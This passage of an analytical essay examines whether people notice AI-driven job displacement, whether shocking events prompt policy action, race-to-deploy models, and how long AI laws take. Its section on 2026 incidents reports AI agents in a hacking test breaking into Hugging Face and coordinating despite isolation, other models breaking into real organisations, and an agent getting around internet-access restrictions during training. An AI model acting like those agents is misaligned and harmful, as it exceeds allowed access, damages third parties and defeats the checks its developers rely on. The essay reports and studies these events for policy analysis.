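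Nobody has shown that people adjust to AI as quickly as they adjust to weather. If the most recent years count for more, as Moore and colleagues found, the gap is smaller than the table shows, because people compare the present with a more recent past. The gap is larger if people remember losing a profession for longer than they remember unusual weather. In either case, the table shows that a faster change produces a larger gap, whatever the exact length of people's memory.

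### Misjudging what comes next

People can notice a change and still misjudge where it is heading. In 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published experiments in which people who extended an exponentially growing series by intuition greatly underestimated its later values. Psychologists call this *exponential growth bias*.

METR's time horizon shows how large such an error could be. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows from one hour to eight hours in the first year, to 64 in the second and to 512 in the third. A person who watched it gain seven hours in the first year might expect it to gain seven more each year, reaching 15 hours and then 22. She noticed the change from the start, but her forecast would be too low by a factor of about four for the second year and about 23 for the third.

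People who make this mistake overestimate the time left, so they may respond late even if they see the problem early. The bias probably matters less for judging displacement than for judging capability, because a straight line has predicted American firms' use of AI quite well. The people most at risk of a bad surprise are those in occupations where use depends on capability reaching some threshold, because little changes for them before then.

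### What records can detect

A society can use records to detect changes that its members don't feel. Moore and colleagues could compare recent weather with that of 1981–1990 because someone had recorded the temperatures. Payroll records let Brynjolfsson and his colleagues find a gap in young people's employment that the unemployment rate would not have shown. Good records considerably weaken the argument that rapid change helps societies notice displacement. A country that keeps them can detect slow displacement as well as fast displacement, and has more years to act when the displacement is slow.

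Fast change also makes records harder to keep, as METR's shortage of long tasks and the Census Bureau's change of question show. Even a perfect record takes time to show a trend. If a statistical office needs five years of data to be confident, a change that takes 200 years will be 2.5 per cent complete by then, while one that takes ten years will be half complete.

The public may still miss a trend that statisticians have detected. Liu and colleagues cite a survey in which many Floridians could not detect five-year rises in local temperature that thermometers had recorded. Personal beliefs and party affiliation influenced their sense of risk more than the temperatures did. How officials present their records therefore matters almost as much as whether they keep them. Going by the lake experiments, a labour ministry would probably get more attention by publishing a list of the occupations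 that hired no beginners this year than an average.

### What Americans have noticed

Most people in the United States have noticed that AI is moving fast. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll of 2,140 adults conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026 by the AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with a research institute at the University of Chicago. Sixty-four per cent said AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8 per cent said too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Another 27 per cent thought the pace was about right, according to the Associated Press report carried by Fortune as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

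Most Democrats (76 per cent) and a smaller majority of Republicans (54 per cent) said "too quickly". Both groups live with the same AI systems, so some of the 22-point difference probably reflects politics, much as it did among the Floridians. Some of the answers may also reflect the news, since leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown that autumn and AI agents had broken into another company's systems in the summer. People who learn of a change from headlines have still noticed it, but their concern may fade faster than that of people who have lost work.

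The poll found that people under 30 were more concerned than people of 60 or over. This is rough evidence against the claim that long memories make people alert. If the claim were right, older people should be the most worried, because they have the most to compare the present with. The Contrarian, an American political news site, reports that the share of adults aged 18 to 29 who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 27 per cent in 2024 to 47 per cent.

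Young people may worry more because they have more at stake. The employment gap that Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found affects only the young. Young adults have also been the quickest to adopt AI, according to earlier AP-NORC research, so they may know its faults better. "More harm than good" could also refer to cheating at school or to the electricity that data centres use. Whichever explanation is right, people seem to react more to their present exposure than to a memory of how things were before. This mildly supports the hopeful argument, because noticing does not depend on the old persuading the young. But groups whom AI has not yet affected may stay calm until it affects them.

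### Noticing the pace without noticing a loss of influence

People can believe AI is developing too fast without believing they have lost any influence to it. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share wanted the government to protect workers. These answers show what people want to avoid, but not whether they think it has begun.

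Another result from the same poll illustrates how a loss of influence could escape notice. According to Labow, 21 per cent of adults had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or an issue in the 2026 midterm elections, and 10 per cent to decide whom to vote for. Choosing whom to vote for is one of the main ways ordinary people influence what happens, though Labow treats these figures as small, and a voter who asks a chatbot for advice still casts her own vote. People who use AI to help them choose probably regard it as a convenience. If their share grew by a few points at each election, this would be the kind of gradual change that people in the temperature condition of the lake experiment tended to underrate.

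Other people see the loss coming and think they can do nothing about it. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota quoted in Fortune, can picture self-driving trucks running day and night on the motorway he uses. His main worry is that people, including him, will lose their jobs, and he says, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Many people don't expect politicians to control it either. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23 per cent chose the Democrats and 21 per cent the Republicans, while 39 per cent trusted neither.

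Theusch's attitude may be common. The FrameWorks Institute, which has studied how Americans think about AI since 2022, finds that one of their most widespread assumptions is that nobody can alter AI's course. A member of its team writes in The Contrarian that people who expect a utopia and people who expect a catastrophe share this assumption, and that it discourages both from looking for solutions. The writer wants more regulation and gives no figures, so it is hard to say how many people think this way. If many do, Hanson is wrong to expect that a public which sees the change clearly will vote to stop it, because people have little reason to vote against a change they think is inevitable.

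Pollsters could measure more directly whether people notice displacement. They could ask people whether an AI system had made a decision about them in the past year, whether they could have found a person with the power to change it, and whether either answer would have been different five years earlier. They would have to repeat the questions every year in the same words, because by the time the answers had changed much, many respondents would have forgotten what they used to expect.

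## Judging whether a shocking event will lead to action

Ron Theusch, the truck driver who expects to lose his job to AI, thinks he can do nothing about it. A bad enough event might persuade people like him, and the politicians they elect, that they can do something. Political scientists call a sudden event that pushes an issue onto the public agenda a *focusing event*. Many people who worry about AI hope for one as a warning shot. Faster change makes such events more likely and more surprising, but leaves less time to act on them. Research on past shocks gives little reason to expect public attention to lead to action by itself.

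### How a shock can change policy

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop largely independently. Occasionally they align and open what Kingdon called a policy window, a short period when officials may pass a proposal they have ignored for years. A disaster can open one by forcing officials to notice a problem, but they still need an available solution and a political reason to adopt it.

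In his study of disasters, *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that greater harm could follow, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at about the same time. Groups with little power have a better chance of being heard when everyone finds out together, because officials who learn of a problem first can settle on an explanation or keep quiet.

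### The missing fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people should not expect a clear signal that AI had become dangerous. (Artificial general intelligence is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.) He drew on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported the smoke, compared with one in ten of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

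Yudkowsky concluded that people can leave without looking foolish when a fire alarm rings, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Smoke is also a sign of fire, but it doesn't create that shared knowledge. He expected no equivalent alarm for AGI, because researchers would keep disagreeing about how close it was until very late.

Yudkowsky has since allowed that a shocking event might happen, but in *Will there be warning shots?*, which accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares doubt that people would learn much from one. They compare AI with the Apollo programme. In January 1967 a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line, and six of the seven later missions that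 set out to land on the moon did so. By contrast, when an AI system misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. On this view, people can learn from a shocking event only if they are already able to interpret it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to draw the wrong lesson from a shocking event. An AI system weak enough to be stopped would differ from the superhuman system they fear most. If a terrorist used a weaker system to make a biological weapon, AI companies could argue that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. They cite COVID-19 as a missed chance to act. It killed millions of people, and scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak, yet governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous.

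Their own counterexample is the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. A shock can evidently lead to drastic action if powerful people have a plan ready, even one that has little to do with the shock.

The point about interpretation applies less to displacement than to superhuman AI. If a bank's managers decide to replace its loan officers with AI, a regulator could ask the managers why, without needing to understand how the model works internally.

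### Eight conditions, and what speed does to them

Campaigners who want to halt development of the most capable AI systems have listed eight conditions that an event must meet to prompt an effective response. They think it quite plausible that no event will ever meet all eight. The speed of AI change affects the conditions in different ways.

| Condition | What it requires | Probable effect of faster change |
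|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event has a realistic chance of happening | Helps: people put systems to use with less testing |
| Timely | It happens while people can still prevent the larger harm | Hurts |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Little effect |
| Sudden | The harm arrives within a short time | Helps |
| Unexpected | It goes beyond what people thought plausible | Helps, until incidents become routine |
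| Attributed to AI | People believe AI caused it, rightly or wrongly | Mixed |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Mixed |
| Response available | Advocates have a workable measure ready | Hurts |

Rapid change helps most by making events more sudden and surprising. The research on weather suggests that people judge the present against the last few years, so an event that would seem ordinary after twenty years of gradual change can still be a shock after three years of rapid change. But incidents can also become routine. Cyberattacks are now so common that another one may surprise nobody unless it does exceptional damage or the AI system involved shows an unexpected ability.

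Faster AI progress leaves less time to act after a warning shot. Suppose one happens when METR's time horizon is six doublings short of the level at which some displacement becomes entrenched. If the horizon doubles every seven months, people have 42 months to act. They have 24 months if it doubles every four months, and less than 18 if it doubles every 89 days. A legislature that needs three years to respond would be in time only in the slowest case, even though the warning was equally clear in all three.

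Fast change also makes it harder to have a response ready. Somebody may spend two years drafting rules for chatbots, and then the first serious incident involves agents that act without a user present. Kingdon's policy window would open, but the prepared proposal would not address what had happened.

How strongly people react to an event seems to depend more on how much it disrupts daily life than on how technically sophisticated it is. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which impressed security specialists but hardly affected anyone else's views. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They didn't touch the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, and drivers queued for petrol.

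It is harder to predict whether people will blame AI for an event and whether they will turn against it. As more people use AI, the public may be quicker to blame it, but when nearly every hacker uses it, investigators will struggle to say what difference it made. A harmful event can also increase demand for AI. Ukraine's military leaders credit robots with reducing casualties, and people who see robots destroyed in place of soldiers may want their own army to buy some. A country that suffers an AI-assisted cyberattack may decide that it needs AI to defend itself.

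An event has to meet all eight conditions, so it can be likely to meet each one but unlikely to meet them all. If an event had an 80 per cent chance of meeting each condition, independently of the others, it would have a 0.8^8, or about 17 per cent, chance of meeting all eight. If there were five such events, independent of one another, the chance that at least one would meet all eight would be about 60 per cent. This is the strongest argument that speed helps, because faster change probably produces more events. However, the events would not really be independent. An incident that passes without consequences makes the next one less surprising, but it also gives advocates time to prepare a measure for it.

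Displacement itself is unlikely to produce a shocking event, because it can happen gradually. The employment gap that Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found among young workers built up over several years, so there was no single day for newspapers to report. A company that dismissed 20,000 clerks in one morning would make the news, but it could reach the same number of staff over a few years, without any such event, if it just stopped hiring clerks.

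### Whether leaders need a catastrophe first

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe think the public could be moved to act without a warning shot. Concern about AI has grown for years, especially quickly in 2026, and job losses could create the will to act even if no AI system ever escaped human control. They argue that predictions of inaction rely on the wrong comparisons. Politicians could wait for a disaster before acting on most dangers because their own lives were not at stake. An AI catastrophe could kill them too, so once they understand this, they should treat AI like a possible war with a rival power. The precedent is nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one.

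The nuclear example supports only half of this argument. Governments understood the danger early, but the United States responded by building the bomb. After the war, the American and Soviet governments both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament but could not agree on how to achieve it. Leaders who recognise a threat to their own lives will act, but they may decide that the safest response is to develop the technology first.

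The argument is also weaker for displacement than for catastrophe, because the people in charge are not as much at risk as everyone else. A minister whose department uses AI to draft its decisions keeps her post and may find the work easier. A company director who replaces his staff with AI may get a bonus. Both might eventually lose influence, but probably later than the people they govern or employ.

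### What legislators did after mass shootings

Mass shootings in the United States are a hard test of the idea that shocks lead to action. They are sudden and horrifying, their cause is clear, and advocates have bills ready. In 2022 Gallup found that 92 per cent of American adults favoured background checks for all gun sales.

Chen and Kappelman (2026), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, tested whether a mass shooting in a state legislator's district changes how that legislator votes. They started with 15,299 state firearms bills that the Giffords Law Center, which campaigns against gun violence, had classed as loosening gun laws, tightening them or neither. They used votes on these bills between 2011 and 2022 to place 14,585 legislators from all 50 states on a scale from permissive to restrictive. They then compared legislators who had a mass shooting in their district with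 those who never did, before and after each shooting.

Across 53 shootings and 90 affected legislators, the average change was close to zero, at about 0.03 standard deviations (a measure of how far legislators typically differ from one another). The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.14 to +0.21. Chen and Kappelman found no significant shift among Democrats or Republicans, after school shootings, or after shootings that killed nine or more people. The affected districts also did not go on to elect legislators with different views on guns.

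The study also shows how a striking case can mislead. In December 2012 a gunman killed twenty children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. John McKinney, the Republican state senator for the area, then helped pass what local media regarded as the country's toughest gun law. His score moved a long way towards restriction, but shifts as large were just as common among legislators who had no shooting in their district. Most of his shift already appears in his score for 2012, and the shooting happened only two weeks before the end of that year.

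In interviews, five Californian legislators said they wanted to act but felt unable to. One Republican said the party had warned that each tweet about gun control would cost a million dollars at the next election. Chen and Kappelman could not confirm this, but they found that the legislator posted nothing about any gun proposal for 181 days after the shooting.

The result is a little narrow because Chen and Kappelman compare affected legislators with others voting in the same years. If a shooting moved legislators all over the country by the same amount, their method would show no effect. They also measure votes, whereas Kingdon and Birkland were mainly interested in which issues politicians take up.

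AI differs from gun policy in ways that could make politicians more responsive. American parties have held fixed positions on guns for decades, and shootings are so frequent that another one rarely surprises anyone. Positions on AI are newer, and the largest group of respondents in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle it. If politicians are more likely to act on an early shock than a late one, fast change could help by bringing the shock before the parties settle into opposing positions. But Democrats in the same poll were already much more likely than Republicans to say AI was developing too quickly.

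### Why a disaster may not stop a race

Companies and governments that compete to build AI have another reason to carry on after a disaster. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race between two players to deploy AGI. Let *V* be the value of AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it turns out safe, *D* the cost to each player if it does not, and *S* the share of the prize that goes to the player who comes second. The expected payoffs are

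leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

A player deploys as soon as leading is worth more than following. The disaster term is the same in both lines, because a catastrophe would hit the follower just as hard, so it cancels. What remains is a threshold for deployment that does not contain *D*:

*V* = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π).

A player who considered only whether deployment was worth the risk would wait for a higher value, (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π), which does rise with *D*. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where each player deploys at an expected loss because it expects the other to deploy if it doesn't.

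To illustrate the effect of a warning shot with invented numbers, let *I* be 1 and π be one half, and suppose the event persuades both players that a catastrophe would cause a loss of 20 rather than 10.

| Runner-up's share of the prize | Cost of catastrophe | Value at which players deploy | Value at which deploying is worth the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 0% | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| 25% | 20 | 4 | 29 |
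| 48% | 20 | 50 | 42 |

The warning nearly doubles the value at which deployment makes sense but doesn't change what the players do. It can even make matters worse if each player believes its own system is safer than its rival's, because the prospect of greater harm then gives each more reason to deploy first. With the same numbers and a five-point advantage in perceived safety, the threshold for deployment falls from 1 to 0 when the harm from a catastrophe rises from 10 to 20.

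Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, because AGI would give its owner dominance in every field. Today, however, several companies sell competing AI models. The lower rows of the table relax this assumption. When the runner-up keeps a quarter of the prize, both players wait a little longer but still deploy far too early. The race still leads them into a loss unless the runner-up's share is close to half. A warning shot could therefore work indirectly, if it led governments to make the winner share the prize or to make whoever deploys an unsafe system pay for it. Tan accepts that a warning shot with this result would be effective.

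The result depends at least as much on another assumption, that a player who waits will see its rival deploy anyway. Tan cites a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which two players decide before the race begins whether to cooperate. In that model, both can hold back, and keep doing so, if the expected harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. A warning shot that raised their estimate of that harm could then lead them to cooperate, but faster progress would give them less time to agree before the race began.

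A warning shot might also lower π, which Tan holds fixed, because developers can learn from an incident that their systems are less safe than they thought. If they revise π from one half to one quarter, the deployment threshold doubles from 2 to 4. They would wait longer because an unsafe system is less likely to win them anything, even though they would still ignore the harm to everybody else.

### The Hugging Face incident

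The nearest thing to a warning shot so far came between 11 and 13 July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated and reported on 26 August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test had joined the attack, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another.

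The incident met several of the eight conditions unusually well. It was sudden, and few people outside the field would have expected hundreds of agents to cooperate in a real attack that nobody had ordered. OpenAI accepted that its agents were responsible, which settled attribution. But the incident had little effect on daily life, because most people have never used Hugging Face.

Other incidents came to light in the following weeks. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests that dated back to April. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The companies took these steps in response:

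| Date in 2026 | Company | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Reported that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools |
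| 28 September | OpenAI | Press reports that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

Most of these dates come from the companies' own announcements. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the release had been shelved and that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Accounts differ on what prompted the September pause. OpenAI's report linked it to the incident of 20 September, whereas the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer.

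The companies reacted within weeks and gave up something of commercial value. This counts against the simplest reading of Tan's model, in which a warning changes nothing. But the early pauses were short, and the companies decided for themselves when to end them. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold on its largest training run. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after it reported its own pause. Epoch AI has since run its office tasks on GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the shelved model.

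The August pause did not prevent another incident. On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest training run, an agent got around its restrictions. A response counts only if it changes the outcome, so OpenAI had not yet finished responding to the July incident. Governments also responded, mostly with inquiries and voluntary agreements.

### The attack on Britain's benefits system

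On 26 November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, detected a cyberattack and took a range of online services down as a precaution. Two days later it confirmed that someone had deliberately tried to gain access, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). At that point officials had disclosed nothing about the source, and nobody had publicly blamed AI.

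The government has since blamed AI without publishing evidence. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the speed and nature of the activity indicated the use of AI tools. Later in the same answer he said, "we are confirming that it was ...". Downing Street kept to the weaker wording. The government did not say which agency had made the assessment, whom it suspected, or whether AI had helped human hackers or run the attack itself. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions against treating the assessment as a completed forensic finding. AI's role is therefore plausible but not established.

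The effect of a focusing event can depend more on what people believe than on what has been proven, and a prime minister's word may be enough to convince much of the public. The disruption was also closer to ordinary life than the attack on Hugging Face, since millions of people use the Department for Work and Pensions' websites. But it was limited, because regular payments continued and the department's *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* reported no evidence that customers' data had been lost. Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, was back online within a week. LBC's *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack on DWP* reports that the state pension and child maintenance platforms followed a week after the attack.

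The attack did not much surprise specialists. Earlier in November, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had warned that the country would probably face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028. The centre had also seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to IBTimes UK, the centre stressed that these attacks exploited old weaknesses and that AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

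If the weaknesses are old, the obvious response is to repair them. Burnham ordered an urgent investigation and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences, which would have made sense after an attack without AI. Mint also quotes him as saying that AI "could tip into a technology that creates significant harm", and he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The backlash condition requires resistance to further AI development, but most of this response concerned protection from AI's misuse. None of it dealt with people losing their roles to AI, which a cyberattack does not reveal.

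The Korea Times mentions another case from the same period that shows why attribution matters. Hackers attacked software that supermarkets across Europe use, and British meat suppliers found that their fridges had warmed up overnight. Spoiled meat is a visceral consequence of a cyberattack, but the newspaper reports no role for AI, so the episode could hardly count as a warning about AI.

### A delay without an incident

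On 30 November, the day Burnham spoke to the committee, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), explained the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company may extend the delay if its safety and security work has not progressed far enough. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones.

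The delay came four days after the attack, but Amodei denied that any incident had prompted it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei called it a proactive step to meet a higher standard, and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. If his account is accurate, the delay is evidence that at least one company will slow down without a catastrophe. The summer's incidents probably made that decision easier, even if none of them directly caused it.

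*Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one. It also claims that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and notes that the company released new models on 9 November. These are fair reasons to question whether the delay was a sacrifice, but they don't prove that there was no delay. The post concedes that a company that lies in a prospectus runs a legal risk.

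Although six weeks is a short time for a legislature, it is fairly long for an AI company. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 27 per cent in six weeks. Mathur reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so a company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it by waiting six weeks. Tan's model helps explain why such a company might still wait. A leader that knows its rivals cannot catch up for some time can weigh the risks as though it had no competitors. But it needs reliable information about their progress, and a rival that learns it is about to lose may rush to deploy an unsafe system first.

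## Estimating how long institutions take to respond

Anthropic's managers could decide on their own to delay its next model, but a legislature must notice a problem, agree on a remedy, pass a law and find people to enforce it. Recent AI laws have taken from one year to nearly seven to get from a proposal to binding duties, and the quickest responses have mostly relied on work done years earlier.

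### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

In 1922, the American sociologist William Ogburn described institutional lag, which he called "cultural lag". He argued that change in modern societies usually starts with inventions. According to the profile *William Fielding Ogburn*, he theorized that inventions tend to accumulate exponentially because each one gives people more things to combine.

One of Ogburn's examples was workmen's compensation, which pays workers who are injured on the job. Germany had a scheme in 1884, but few American states had one until about 1910, although they could have copied Germany's at any time. Among the obstacles Ogburn listed were that most state legislatures met only every two years, and that other groups in society would have to pay for the change the workers needed. The second obstacle applies to AI as well, since a young programmer who cannot find a first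 job needs a change that employers and their customers may not want.

Ogburn also saw that a lag is hard to measure when change is gradual, because nobody can say what year industrial accidents became common enough to justify compensation. Any estimate of response time depends on a similar choice of starting date.

Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) collected essays on the pacing problem in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Gary Marchant's chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), argues that legal oversight is, if anything, slowing down while technology accelerates, which leaves some problems under outdated rules and others without meaningful rules. In one of his examples, the US Congress gave a clean-air statute deadlines that assumed a fixed limit on ozone pollution, although the statute also required the Environmental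 Protection Agency to keep revising that limit. Enforcing the original deadlines after a revision would have been absurd.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and implement. Some existing rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, but developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers. A model below the threshold can therefore be more capable than lawmakers expected. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", close to the Collingridge dilemma, in which governments may entrench a rule that does not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

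Still, some laws keep working when technology changes quickly. A rule that lets a refused borrower appeal to a human loan officer works the same way when the bank's model becomes ten times better, but a rule that depends on a particular measure of computing power may not. Good drafting can therefore keep a law from going out of date, though it cannot help people who are displaced before the law takes effect.

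### How long the EU's AI Act took

A response passes through six stages: somebody in authority recognises the problem, the problem reaches the political agenda, officials draft a measure, a legislature adopts it, the measure enters into force, and regulators enforce it. The European Union's AI Act is a good case to time because it is the most ambitious AI law so far and its dates are public. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring.

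| Stage | Event that marks it | Date | Months since previous event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The European Commission publishes an AI strategy | April 2018 | – |
| Agenda | The Commission's incoming president promises legislation | July 2019 | 15 |
| Drafting | The Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | 21 |
| Adoption | National governments give final approval | May 2024 | 37 |
| Entry into force | The Act takes legal effect | August 2024 | 3 |
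| Enforcement | The main high-risk duties start to apply | December 2027 | 40 |

The Act's main high-risk duties come 80 months after its proposal. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it would double 20 times in that period and grow by a factor of about a million. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would double 11.4 times and grow by a factor of about 2,800. The older rate better describes the years when the Act was under negotiation. The faster rate would apply to a response of the same length that began now, if the recent trend continued.

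Even the 80-month figure excludes the three years between the Commission's 2018 strategy and the proposal. Counted from the strategy, the response takes 116 months, or nearly ten years. This count may overstate the delay, because in 2018 the Commission had noticed AI in general and not any particular displacement.

Legislative debate accounts for only half of the 80-month delay, and the other half comes after the Act entered into force. The Act originally gave companies and regulators two years to prepare, so the high-risk duties would have applied from August 2026. The EU then postponed them by 16 months, largely because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. At the recent rate, 16 months is long enough for four doublings. Negotiating the Act twice as fast would have saved about 20 months, only slightly more than the postponement added.

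The Act also shows that a slow law can be adapted to new technology while it is being negotiated. The 2021 proposal barely covered general-purpose models. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) recounts how the EU sped up its negotiations to deal with such models after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The resulting duties have applied since August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release and more than two years before the high-risk duties that the Commission had proposed first.

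The high-risk duties, however, matter more for displacement. They cover systems that assess loan applicants, and they require oversight by a person who can override the system. A bank that had to keep such overseers would find it harder to lay off everyone who understood lending.

### American states: quick signatures, uneven results

Several American states have moved faster than the EU. The last column shows the time between each law's adoption (or entry into force, for the EU) and the start of its main duties.

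| Law | Main dates | Wait before the duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Proposed April 2021, in force August 2024, duties from December 2027 | 40 months |
| California's SB 53 | Introduced January 2025, signed September 2025, in force January 2026 | 3 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | Introduced March 2025, signed December 2025, in force January 2027 | 12 months |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed July 2026, audits from 2028 | At least 17 months |
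| Colorado's AI Act | Introduced April 2024, signed May 2024, replaced May 2026 | The duties never applied |

California's law took about a year from introduction to entry into force, long enough for three doublings. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the law requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also tell the state within 24 hours about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law is similar but allows 72 hours.

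California's response was less sudden than the new law's dates suggest. It took 23 months, counted from the introduction of a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The governor vetoed that bill in September 2024, and its sponsor came back with a milder one. A law can also take effect quickly if it mostly makes existing practice mandatory, and the new law required little that large developers were not already doing, at least on paper. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated voluntary safety frameworks in 2025.

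Colorado's legislature at first moved even faster, passing its AI Act about a month after the bill was introduced. The law dealt with AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and its duties were due to begin in February 2026. Legislators postponed them until June, and *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) notes that they then replaced the Act in May. The governor had signed it two years earlier, and its duties had never taken effect.

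Lawmakers postponed both the EU's high-risk duties and Colorado's Act, which deal with decisions about people's jobs and loans. California's SB 53, which deals with catastrophes, took effect on time. Two delays are not much evidence, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. SB 53 binds a few large developers, while a rule about hiring or lending binds thousands of firms that have to change how they work, and many of them will ask for more time. If so, laws against displacement will tend to take effect more slowly than laws against disasters.

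### Laws that exist only on paper

Gaikwad and colleagues report that the number of state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024. States seem to be responding quickly, but this count doesn't measure the laws' effects. Gaikwad and colleagues also cite reviewers who checked public records for 45 federal requirements on AI and could confirm that agencies had implemented fewer than 40 per cent of them. Some agencies may have complied without leaving a public record, so the true share is probably higher.

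Governments can also withdraw a protection soon after they grant it. In 2024 the American government told its agencies to notify people affected by their AI systems, let them opt out, and give them human review and a way to appeal. The policy that replaced these rules in April 2025 kept appeals and human oversight but dropped the notice and opt-out requirements. Under both sets of rules, agencies had to keep inventories of the AI they used.

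Gaikwad and colleagues found something similar in North Carolina, where they interviewed nine members of the state's AI council and compared its policies with documents from 18 other states. The state must already track its own AI systems. It also directs agencies to notify people AI may affect, but the policy says that it creates no enforceable right. Procedures for challenging a decision were still only recommendations. So although the state has begun to monitor its own use of AI, a resident who suspects that a system refused her application still has no AI-specific way to make an official reconsider it.

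### What made some responses fast

Italy gave the fastest well-known response to ChatGPT. At the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked the service there. It restored access about four weeks later, after adding privacy information, an age check and a way for people to keep their data out of training. Currie and colleagues present the episode as an example of the pacing problem, because ChatGPT was already widely used by the time anyone acted. But four months is very fast for a government, and OpenAI did change its product.

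The Italian authority could respond within a few months because it already had a law to use, the General Data Protection Regulation. That law had taken 76 months to go from the European Commission's proposal in January 2012 to application in May 2018, almost as long as the AI Act's 80. It also limited the authority, which could object to how OpenAI handled personal data but not to a newspaper replacing its writers with ChatGPT.

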